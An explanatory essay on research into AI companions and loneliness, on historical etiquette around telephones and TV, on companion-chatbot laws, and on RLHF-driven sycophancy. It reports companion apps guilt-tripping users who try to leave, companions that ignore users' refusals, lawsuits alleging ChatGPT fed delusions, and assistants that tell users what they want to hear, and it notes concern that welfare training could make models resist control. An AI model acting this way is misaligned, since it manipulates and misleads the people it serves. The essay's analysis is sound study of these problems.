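Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), thinks this second part matters a great deal. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Li says that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". In Li's experiment, described below, the chatbot's messages contained more signs of understanding and care than human partners' messages did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. If people feel less lonely partly because they matter to somebody, a chatbot that needs nothing from them cannot help with that part, however kind its replies are.

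Users can, to some extent, look after a companion. De Freitas points out that companions express needs and troubles of their own, and cites an audit of five companion apps in which all five used emotional pressure when people tried to leave. One message read "I exist solely for you, remember?" Users may then feel responsible for the companion and stay to look after it. De Freitas expects this to reduce their human contact, because they give a program care that they might have given to a friend or a parent.

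Both accounts are still conjecture. Li's experiment did not vary whether students could help the chatbot, and De Freitas proposes his idea as a prediction to test. A companion that regularly asks for advice could test both. Its users should become less lonely if giving care is enough, but not if someone has to benefit from the care.

### From fifteen minutes to a year

The shortest studies are the most encouraging. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people talk to chatbots and report how lonely they felt. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a chatbot told to be useless had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one reduced loneliness slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. After one 15-minute conversation with a chatbot, people felt better about as much as those who had talked to another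 human. The friendly chatbot also helped more than watching YouTube or doing nothing, mainly because people felt heard.

The researchers also asked people to talk to the friendly chatbot, Jessie, for 15 minutes a day for a week. Loneliness fell after each conversation, but the relief did not build up from day to day. Jessie helped more than people had expected. It ran on GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes a few human touches, such as a notice that "Jessie is writing" and a memory of the last 40 messages.

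In Li's two-week experiment, researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks on the messaging app Discord. One group texted another first-year student they did not know. A second chatted with "Sam", a chatbot built to listen, sympathise and check in like a caring friend. The third wrote one sentence in a journal. Students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the experiment and again on day 15. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did, although it left students in a less negative mood.

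De Freitas objects that the students in the human pairs met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam kept any memory between sessions. The meeting could explain some of the benefit of the human pairs, which matters when comparing a human's messages with a chatbot's. It matters less to a university deciding whether to pair up new students or give them an app, because a chance to meet is part of what another student offers. The human pairs were also the most likely to carry on after the study ended.

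Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games, and asked for timestamped screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought their relationships had fared. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which would be large for ten minutes a day.

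People who wanted company more at the start saw more human qualities in Replika, and people who saw more of these qualities reported a greater effect on their relationships, usually a good one. Their scores on the separate questionnaire about social health did not show a corresponding change. They may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaire did not capture, or their fondness for Replika may have led them to credit it.

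Three larger trials lasted about four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation, some personal and some not. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers found no significant effect of the version or the kind of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer fared worse, whichever version they had. Everybody had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without one.

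Kirk and colleagues adjusted numbers inside a language model to vary the chatbot's warmth in steps, from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. Warm chatbots were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4. People had tired a little of the warm ones and come to like the cold ones more. They also became sadder each week about conversations ending, and more so with the warm chatbots. After a month, the chatbot's warmth had made no measurable difference to their loneliness, social contact, depression or general well-being.

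The largest trial took place in France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family. The AI group nevertheless rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

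A trial that big can pick up very small effects. According to the researchers' advance registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), even the smaller sample they had planned could reliably detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations. The French result is therefore good evidence of harm on average, but not of large harm. The researchers chose not to see the conversations, and no group spent the same time on personal matters without AI, for instance in a diary, so the harm might come from dwelling on one's problems every day. Louis Fréget suggested something similar to Osmonbekov, that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional subjects with a chatbot ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics with one.

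At least one trial of this length or longer had better results. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who received a wellness companion became less lonely than students who did not, and also felt more connected to their university. An app designed for well-being may direct people towards others in ways that an ordinary chatbot does not.

The study of older people is the least conclusive. Valerie Jones, a communications researcher at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, gave an Amazon Echo speaker to 34 people over 50 who lived alone and asked them to use it for at least half an hour a day. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, reports that their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and fell more among those whose Echo had a screen for video calls. One of them, a man in his sixties with no children and a mild cognitive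 impairment, used the device to call his niece. An Echo with a screen is partly a telephone, and this call would have cheered him up even if Alexa could not hold a conversation.

Two studies cover about a year, and both are observational. In one, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that people who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and that this use in turn predicted greater emotional isolation four months later. People who felt less socially connected in general also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection.

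The other long study followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented or borrowed characters. A first survey covered 1,131 users, of whom 244 shared their chats. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), fewer than 12 percent named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but about half described the chatbot as something like a friend or partner, and more than 80 percent of the shared chats involved emotional or social support. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, heavy use was associated with lower well-being, most strongly for those who had come for company.

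For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, an average of 12 months apart. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later and to tell it more about themselves. Those still deeply involved had lower well-being, and the difference was mostly associated with spending less time with others in person.

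People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people. One standard deviation more time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a small loss of well-being through reduced time with people, about 0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. A user may have turned to the chatbot because friends had moved away.

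### Why the relief often fails to last

The table sets out what each study compared.

| Length | Study | Comparison | Chosen by chance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | De Freitas and colleagues | A person, YouTube or nothing | Yes | Less lonely, about as much as with a person |
| 2 weeks | UBC Psychology | Another student or a journal | Yes | No less lonely than with a journal |
| 21 days | Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Yes | No clear difference |
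| 4 weeks | Fang and colleagues | Other versions of the chatbot | Yes, for the version only | No clear difference between versions |
| 4 weeks | Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder chatbots | Yes, for the warmth only | No clear difference between chatbots |
| 4 weeks | Fréget and colleagues | Life as usual | Yes | Lonelier |
| 3 months | Jones's Echo study | The same people beforehand | No | Slightly less lonely |
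| 1 year | Folk and Dunn's survey | The same people in earlier surveys | No | More emotional isolation after more use |
| 1 year | Zhang and colleagues | Lighter users | No | Lower well-being with sustained use |

Short and long studies differ partly because they measure different things. In short studies, people report how they feel right after a conversation. Longer studies use questionnaires with statements such as "I have nobody to talk to", which Bennett quotes from the scale that Jones used. A good chat with Jessie can cheer someone up without making that statement any less true. Li's students were in a better mood after talking to Sam, but their loneliness had not changed two weeks later.

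The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. A friendly chatbot can more easily improve on YouTube or an empty room than on another student who is also new and nervous and might turn up at lunch. In the French trial, the comparison was people's ordinary lives, which include partners, colleagues and cousins. Much of the apparent disagreement disappears if talking to a chatbot is better than doing nothing and worse than talking to a person.

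Novelty also wears off, as the shrinking advantage of Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots shows. A 15-minute study is too short to show whether people lose touch with friends. That takes at least weeks, because someone has to turn down an invitation or put off a call several times before the other person stops trying. Relieving loneliness may even speed this up, if loneliness is part of what makes people call each other.

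Part of the gap in the year-long surveys probably exists because lonely people are more likely to use AI companions. CRÉDOC, a French institute that studies living conditions, found that 40 percent of people who used AI for emotional or social purposes always or often felt lonely, compared with 18 percent of everyone else.

Repeated surveys partly solve this problem, because they show what came first. Folk and Dunn found that isolation rose after chatbot use as well as before it. But someone whose marriage starts to fail in March might talk to a chatbot in April and feel isolated in August, both because of the marriage. Only random assignment rules out such explanations. The trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of chatbot people used, so they give good evidence about voices and warmth but poor evidence about whether to use a chatbot at all. Although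 the MIT and OpenAI trial was randomised, its finding that heavier users did worse is therefore only a correlation.

Jones's study could be misleading in the opposite direction. Everyone received a speaker, help setting it up and attention from a research team. People who join a study when they feel particularly low also tend to feel somewhat better three months later, even without a speaker.

In most of the randomised trials, ordinary people are told to talk to a chatbot, so the results may understate what someone gets from a companion they have chosen, named and talked to for two years. A deactivation experiment with devoted Replika users would be more informative but much harder to run.

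A conversation with a friendly chatbot probably relieves loneliness for a few hours. Using one every day for weeks does not reduce loneliness for the average person, and personal conversations may increase it slightly. The finding about daily use rests mainly on the French trial and Li's. Flattering chatbots may also do more harm than neutral ones. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who talked to a flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people who talked to a neutral one.

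### Do lonely people gain or lose?

A few people may gain a great deal. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3 percent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Nobody can know what would have happened without the app, but it would be wrong to dismiss this possible benefit, which a questionnaire on general loneliness would hardly detect.

A more worrying argument from the 2026 research on Character.AI is that companions will widen the gap between people with many social ties and people with few. Stanford HAI describes a vicious circle in which people with small social networks are drawn to companions, use them intensively, have less contact with other people as a result, become lonelier and use the companions even more. Sociable people, meanwhile, treat companions as entertainment and keep socializing as before. The result would be the rich-get-richer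 pattern that HomeNet found among early internet users.

The evidence for the first step is strong. Besides its figures on loneliness, CRÉDOC's survey found that 17 percent of people with four or five complaints such as insomnia, nervousness and depression used AI for emotional purposes, compared with 6 percent of people with none. The next step, that lonely people lose more contact than others when they use a companion, is much less certain. It relies on the link between heavy use and low well-being among people with few confidants, which would also appear if people simply used companions more during bad periods of their lives. The French trial is large enough to test this step by comparing the effect on people who were already lonely in January with the effect on everyone else.

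Sasin, however, reports that in the Harvard experiments the daily chats worked better for lonelier people. This does not contradict the vicious circle, because people who get the most relief from each conversation also have the most reason to come back. The chats could both relieve loneliness and reduce contact with other people. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating for someone who is starving and has nothing else to eat.

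Some people, such as a widow of 85 who cannot leave her flat, have little human contact for an AI companion to replace. Dunn, who led the research on students, told UBC Psychology that companions might be valuable for more isolated people such as elderly adults, because students have many other chances to meet someone. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Like Jones's result, this fits the idea that isolated people gain. But one would also expect this from grateful participants in a programme that gave them some attention, and Dunn says that nobody knows whether chatbots help or harm the severely lonely.

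Whether a lonely person has potential friends within reach therefore probably matters more than how many friends they have. A shy first-year student and a housebound widow may give the same answers on a loneliness questionnaire, but the student is surrounded by people in the same position, and an evening with a companion may prevent a friendship that would otherwise have started. If that is right, companions will do the most harm to lonely young people, who are also the keenest users, and the most good to old and ill people, who are the least likely to install one without help. De Freitas thinks that teenagers, and older people who have lost relatives or pets they used to look after, are especially likely to feel responsible for a companion that says it needs them.

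Isolated people seem to gain most reliably when a machine leads them to another person, as when Richard called his niece through his speaker or a messaging app paired up Li's students. Language models can do this too. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Dunn and others in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's encouragement did not spoil the real conversation, even when it went differently from the rehearsal.

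## Manners, household rules and laws

People have not yet agreed whether someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot should tell the other person. The telephone, television and smartphone raised similar questions, which often took decades to settle.

A habit, such as checking a phone in a lift, is something many people do without minding whether others do it too. A norm, such as silencing a phone at a funeral, is behaviour people expect of one another, and they disapprove of anyone who departs from it. A household rule, such as leaving phones outside the bedroom, applies in one home and rests on the authority of whoever sets it, usually a parent. A law applies to a whole state or country, and courts can punish people who break it. Much of the United States now has laws that keep phones out of lessons. Companies also make rules, and enforce them by cutting off service.

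### "Hello", invitations and swearing

The first telephones permanently connected two places, so a caller shouted something to get the attention of someone at the other end. Alexander Graham Bell favoured "Ahoy", the sailors' hail. Thomas Edison suggested "Hello" to the president of a Pittsburgh telegraph company in 1877, according to Hagley's *On this date in 1877, inventor Thomas Edison suggested "Hello"*. "Hello" came from a shout for calling hounds or summoning a ferry, and etiquette writers thought it vulgar.

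Angus Hibbard, general manager of the Chicago Telephone Company, thought "Hello" a proper way to answer the telephone but cared more about what the caller said next. In a 1900 article, reprinted in The Saturday Evening Post's *Bad Manners on the Line* (2016), he described a caller named Brown who responds to "Hello" by demanding to know who is speaking. The clerk asks Brown the same question, and by the time Brown reaches the right man he is too irritated to do business. Hibbard wanted callers to give their own name at once and ask for the person they wanted. A well-known attack on "Hello" asked whether anyone would rush into an office and blurt it out. Smithsonian magazine attributes it to a social critic, but Futility Closet's *Brave New World* identifies it as the winning entry in an essay contest that Bell ran in 1910.

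Callers said "Hello" for decades while experts told them not to, and the greeting eventually became accepted. Emily Post, the leading American authority on etiquette, accepted it by the 1920s. The journalist Clive Thompson, quoted in Bobulate's *Clive Thompson on the history of "hello" and its etiquette*, dates the end of the dispute to the 1940s. The dates probably differ because most people had stopped caring by the time Post approved, but a few objectors held out for another twenty years.

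The rules about invitations changed faster. In 1901 the etiquette author Annie Randall White wrote that inviting an acquaintance to dinner by telephone was "never excusable, save among very intimate friends". By 1911 an advice column, excerpted in Etiquipedia's *Etiquette and Invitations by Phone* (2025), said that custom was "rapidly removing prejudice" against such calls, even for formal gatherings. A hostess who telephoned got her answer at once instead of waiting perhaps a week for a written reply. The column, also reproduced in Click Americana's *Good form*, still required written replies to written invitations, partly because a maid might forget to pass on a spoken one.

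In the 1920s Post accepted the telephone for informal invitations but kept engraved cards for formal ones. She gave a set wording for the call, and described houses that kept blank slips in the pantry so servants could write down an invitation and the person invited could cross out "accept" or "regret". White's prohibition had lasted about twenty years before hostesses, who had the most to gain from a quick answer, overturned it.

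Companies dealt with swearing themselves, and much sooner. In Cincinnati in 1882, a customer named A. H. Pugh told the telephone company that if it could not connect the call it could "shut up your damn telephone". The company removed Pugh's telephone, Pugh sued to get it back, and the courts sided with the company, according to American Heritage's *1882 One Hundred Years Ago* (2024). By 1900 Hibbard's company kept a record of customers who abused its operators, many of them young women. It warned repeat offenders that it would remove their telephones and stop them from using any others if it recognised them. In the Kentucky case *Bond v. Starkey*, a doctor and the owner of a local telephone system had both sworn during an argument about the service in 1911. The owner removed the doctor's telephone, a penalty the doctor could not impose in return, and the court upheld the decision.

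States then passed laws against foul language on the telephone. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Telegraph and Telephones* (1907) punished obscene language on a public line with a fine of up to 100 dollars or up to 30 days in jail. Legislators declared an emergency so that the act would take effect at once, because no existing law forbade such language. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to punish as a misdemeanor a person who shall curse* (1910) set a similar fine for cursing or abusing anyone by telephone. In *Darnell v. State* (1913), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals upheld R. H. Darnell's conviction for vulgar and profane language. Fischer, whom Futility Closet quotes, found that the telephone companies themselves had obtained such laws.

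Companies also tried persuasion. AT&T promoted a "Telephone Pledge" to be as courteous on the line as face to face. In newspaper advertisements from 1916 to 1919, described in *Early Telephone Etiquette*, Bell told customers to identify themselves, to remember that the other person could not see their expression, and not to get angry at a wrong number. The historical paper *Disciplining Telephone Users* argues that the companies were training customers more than teaching them manners, because they wanted quick, predictable calls. Many customers ignored the advice, but by the 1920s Americans answered promptly and followed a script. The companies got much of what they wanted, but they did not decide what the telephone was for, as the rise of calls for gossip showed.

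### Television and the parents who made no rules

Television produced few manners that visitors or neighbours enforced. Most of the rules were parents' rules for children, and many parents had none. In *The People Look at Television*, Steiner (1963) surveyed 1,170 American parents of children under fifteen. He found that 41 percent said they had definite rules about viewing, while 34 percent said they let the children decide always or nearly always. Steiner suspected that 41 percent was too high, since parents would rather claim to have rules than admit to having none.

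Parents' rules mostly didn't address what worried them most. Violence was their chief complaint about programmes, yet only about 5 percent mentioned any rule against it. The most common rule was bedtime, which is older than television. One parent had sent a child out of the room during a violent scene and regretted it because "he cried so loud I couldn't even see the end of the show". Steiner suggested that parents may make rules about what they can realistically enforce, or what inconveniences them, rather than what they fear.

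After half a century of television, household rules about watching it were still not universal. According to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Daily Media Use Among Children and Teens Up Dramatically*, 28 percent of Americans aged 8 to 18 in 2009 said they had a rule about how long they could watch, and 46 percent said they had one about which programmes they could watch. In 64 percent of homes the television was usually on during meals. These figures come from children, who may forget rules or deny having them, so comparing them with Steiner's survey of parents cannot show that rules became less common. Children with some rule about media spent nearly three hours less a day on it than children with none, though parents who set rules probably differ in other ways too.

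In the 1990s American regulators tried to help parents. Programmes began to carry ratings, and new televisions came with the V-chip, a device that lets parents block programmes by rating. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents, Children and the Television Ratings System* (1998), 30 percent of children aged 10 to 17 said that their family barred programmes with certain ratings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Public Policy, Family Rules and Children's Media Use in the Home* concluded that neither the V-chip ratings nor the three-hour rule, which required broadcasters to show educational programmes for children, did much to help parents guide what children watched. Having the device did not make parents more willing to quarrel over television.

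### Phones at the table and in the classroom

A phone takes its owner's attention away from whoever is in the room. In 1880 Mark Twain wrote a comic sketch of a telephone call his wife made, giving only the half he could hear. Smithsonian magazine compares this with Turkle's interviews with college students, who described texting secretly while pretending to keep eye contact with their friends. The students disliked this in others but did it themselves. Many families try to keep phones away from dinner, but such norms are only half settled, because most people both endorse and break them.

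Schools quickly went further. In 2018, teachers in the United States mostly decided for themselves whether to allow smartphones (Prinstein and Evans, 2026, *Cell Phone Policies in Schools*). By late 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had laws or policies on phones in schools, 22 of them passed that year, and the number of states has since reached at least 40. Pennsylvania's governor signed one of the latest laws on 26 October 2026. It requires schools to keep phones away from students from the first bell to the last, including at lunch and recess, by the start of the 2027–28 school year. Greenwood (2026), in *Map shows states banning phones in classrooms as Pennsylvania signs bill*, lists exceptions for medical needs, disabilities and learning English, and notes that Utah's new law covers "emerging technologies" as well as phones.

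Other countries also banned phones in schools during the same years. The GEM Report's *To ban or not to ban* (2025), from the team that monitors education for UNESCO, counted bans in 60 education systems at the end of 2023 and 79 a year later. By March 2026 the count was 114, or 58 percent of countries (Business Today, 2026).

Legislators banned phones in schools before studies had shown that bans raise test scores, and the gains measured since have been small. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) followed about 3.3 million American students in 4,600 schools and compared those whose schools locked phones in pouches with similar students elsewhere. The pouches raised yearly progress in reading and mathematics by about 0.01 standard deviations, which the researchers equate with one to two weeks of teaching. *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny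 or zero academic gains* (Barshay, 2026) notes that an effect ten times larger would still count as small. An earlier national study found almost no effect on school averages, and one in Florida found a gain of 0.6 percentile points. Thomas Kane, a Harvard economist who worked on the pouch study, replies that a pouch costs about 25 dollars, while tutoring costs thousands per student.

Schools also had reasons other than test scores to ban phones. In a federal survey of 1,490 public schools, nearly three-quarters of school leaders thought that phones harmed students' mental health and attention. Teachers could also see the phones, and a ban spares them an argument several times a lesson, regardless of its effect on reading.

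### How long rules take, and who pushes them

The dates below are rough, because nobody records the day on which people stop disapproving.

| Rule or norm | Starting point | When it settled | Who pushed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" as a greeting | 1877 | 1920s to 1940s, after about 45 to 65 years | Callers, against etiquette writers |
| Informal invitations by telephone | Unacceptable in 1901 | 1920s, after about 20 years | Hostesses |
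| No swearing on the line | 1876, first telephones | Company penalty by 1882, state laws from 1907 | Telephone companies |
| Limits on children's television | Early 1950s | Never became general | Individual parents |
| No phones at the table | 2007, first iPhone | Still unsettled | Relatives and friends at the table |
| No phones at school | 2007, first iPhone | Law in at least 40 states by 2026, after about 19 years | Teachers, parents and governors |

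Norms form where one person's use of a device bothers someone else in the room or on the line. Telephone operators heard callers swear, and teachers see students using phones. The telephone company had a reason to act because it employed the operators, and the power to act because it owned the telephones. It was also the quickest to make a rule. Parents could switch off the television, but it kept their children busy, so they benefited from not enforcing a limit. A norm therefore seems to require both annoyance and someone who can stop the use without losing much by it.

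Private chatbot use mostly does not meet the first condition, because other people don't see it. A man who asks ChatGPT about a rash, or talks to an AI companion after his family has gone to bed, does not disturb anyone. If the pattern holds, manners for AI will form first where its use affects other people, and rules for private use will come late or from legislators.

### Messages, partners and children

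AI reaches people other than its user most often through messages it helped to write. In a Pew survey of September 2025, 76 percent of American adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people, and 53 percent had little or no confidence that they could. A norm of telling recipients about AI use would meet that wish, but people who follow it lose some trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran thirteen experiments in which people consistently placed less trust in those who admitted using AI than in those who did not mention it.

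Bell's advice to say who was calling spread more easily than a norm of disclosing AI use probably will, because callers who gave their names got through faster. Someone who admits that ChatGPT wrote a condolence letter gains nothing and may hurt the reader. The norm is likely to depend on the occasion. People will probably accept AI-written business email without comment, much as they accepted telephoned invitations to informal dinners, but expect personal letters, apologies and wedding speeches to be people's own work. The 1911 column's principle that a reply should match the manner of the invitation could easily extend to AI, since a friend who has written three careful pages may reasonably resent a generated answer. Readers often cannot detect AI writing, so most breaches will go unpunished and the norm will spread more slowly.

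People can carry on a romance with a chatbot while their spouse or girlfriend is somewhere else. The telephone raised a milder version of this worry, because suitors could use it to avoid the front door, where parents had supervised courtship. Smithsonian magazine quotes a writer in *Electrical World* who imagined suitors serenading young women by wire, safe from their fathers' "shot guns and bull dogs". The Wheatley Institute found that some young adults with human partners regularly use romantic chatbots. Couples will have to decide whether that is infidelity, often after one of them finds a conversation by accident.

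Couples already disagree about pornography and about messages to former partners, so they will probably disagree about chatbots too. An AI partner resembles pornography in that no other person is involved, and an affair in that the user confides in it and may hide it. Secrecy is likely to matter more than the technology. Someone who discovers a year of tender messages has been deceived even if a chatbot wrote the replies, which isn't true of a partner who knows about the chatbot and doesn't mind.

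Stigma also makes norms slower to form, because people who hide a practice cannot easily agree with their neighbours on how to do it decently. Women on Douban, for example, valued AI boyfriends partly because nobody would gossip about them. Users can still work out norms among themselves, and Feng and colleagues cite research on online communities where they exchange technical help and argue about which personal ties with AI are acceptable. These communities may come to tolerate much that their members' families would not.

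Users who build their own companions also make their own rules. The women whom Feng and colleagues interviewed set limits on what their agents could do, and typically added enforced limits after breakdowns. In some of the open-source systems that the researchers inspected, program code blocks unwanted actions, but in others a limit may not hold because it is only a written instruction to the language model. Companion systems often stored a user's refusal as another fact about the relationship, and the configuration determined whether it prevented the next approach. A person who keeps ringing after being told to stop may feel ashamed or lose a friend, but a companion that keeps sending messages faces neither consequence, so its developer has to build in good manners.

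Parents have less control over chatbots than they had over television, because they are often unaware of their children's use. A rule about bedtime or phones upstairs will limit chatbots along with everything else on the phone, and many families will probably make no further rules. Finer controls may not help much. Studies cited by Feng and colleagues found that smart speaker owners made limited use of mute buttons and recording histories, and parents made similarly limited use of the V-chip in televisions. Parents and experts also want different safeguards for young people, partly because closer monitoring of a teenager's conversations reduces the teenager's privacy. Schools can do more, because a ban on phones during the day also removes the chatbots on them, but students can still use chatbots on laptops and in the evening.

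### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have moved faster on AI companions than they did on the telephone. North Dakota made telephone profanity a crime 31 years after Bell's invention, while California and New York had laws on companion chatbots within three years of ChatGPT's release. The new laws apply to the companies that provide the chatbots, whereas the telephone laws punished users.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer users who show them to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

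California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, was enacted in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must disclose that a chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must publish their procedure for handling talk of suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least 1,000 dollars per violation, so enforcement does not depend on the attorney general alone.

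Hibbard blamed bad telephone manners on callers who forgot that they were speaking to a person and not into "a hole in the end of an iron arm". The three-hour reminders address the opposite mistake, which is forgetting that a companion is a program. They are easy to provide and check, but a user may know this and still be attached to the companion. The women in Feng and colleagues' study had built their companions themselves and still felt that the companions made their own choices. The duty to respond to suicidal users seems more likely than the reminders to prevent serious harm.

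China has proposed regulating conversations with AI more closely than the American laws do. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of excessive dependence, and let users leave easily. A human would have to take over when a user spoke explicitly of suicide, and minors would need a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship. To detect dependence, a company would have to analyse its users' feelings, so this protection would also be a form of surveillance. The American laws require some monitoring too, but mainly for signs of danger to life.

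Governments are also investigating and suing. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, above all for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot fed delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that its protections for different ages lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on common policies. The courts have yet to test the allegations. The suits still matter for norms, because a court can examine, long afterwards, private conversations that no relative or neighbour saw.

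### Rules on how people treat AI

Telephone companies disconnected customers who abused operators. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a comparable rule for abuse of its models, banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" from 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and research. Operators clearly had moral status, meaning that their treatment mattered for their own sake, but Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models do.

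Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In December, TechSpot reported, he also called the protection of model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That argument does not depend on whether models are conscious, since a model could act to protect itself without feeling anything. It applies more directly to what a company teaches its models than to what it forbids its customers, but a model may also learn about the rules for customers from its training text.

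The ban on cruelty to chatbots is unlikely to become an ordinary social norm soon. Nobody else hears most of this cruelty, and many people will share Suleyman's view that it hurts no one. The kitchen speaker is the most likely exception. Parents might never know how their son speaks to a chatbot on his phone, but they can hear him shouting insults at Alexa. They may tell him to stop because they do not want to listen to it or do not want him to talk to people that way.

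## Sycophancy: an adviser that agrees with you

Telephone companies had to teach their customers courtesy, whereas developers train AI assistants to be courteous from the start. This training can go too far and produce an assistant that tries to please people by telling them they are right when they are not.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Writers use the word loosely. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of research on delusions associated with AI, notes that it can mean endorsing a belief, elaborating on it, gushing, or mirroring the user's emotions. Some of these are faults only in certain circumstances.

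Suppose a man backs out of a friend's birthday dinner ten minutes before it starts because he is tired. The friend is angry, and the man asks an AI assistant whether he did anything wrong.

| Quality | Example answer | What it adapts to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Thank you for explaining. I do think you let your friend down, and an apology would help." | The wording |
| Empathy | "It's miserable to be told off when you're already exhausted. Your friend was probably hurt too." | The attention to feelings |
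| Personalisation | "You've said you find phone calls hard, so you could apologise in a short message tonight." | The practical advice |
| Sycophancy | "You did nothing wrong. You listened to your body, and a real friend would understand." | The verdict |

An assistant can be polite, empathetic and personal while still telling the man he was at fault. A sycophantic one changes its verdict to suit him. One way to check is to imagine the friend describing the same evening to the assistant. If it would tell the friend that the man behaved badly but tell the man that he didn't, it is siding with whoever asks.

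In a 2026 *Nature* article, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### How approval turns into agreement

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then adjusts the assistant to write high-scoring answers more often.

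*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises research which found that people often prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct. The reward model trained on these choices has no separate information about what is true, so it learns to score agreement highly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how training on a reward model changes the probability of each answer. In the most common kind of reward model, the gap between two answers' scores determines how often people are expected to prefer one to the other. With a gap of zero, they choose each half the time, and with a gap of 0.5, they choose the higher-scoring one about 62 percent of the time. Ideal training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of the training, and rescales the results to add up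 to 100 percent.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 40 percent of the time before this training, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than correcting ones. Agreement rises to 52 percent with β at 1 and to 75 percent with β at 3, so a mild preference among the raters can make the assistant agree much more often.

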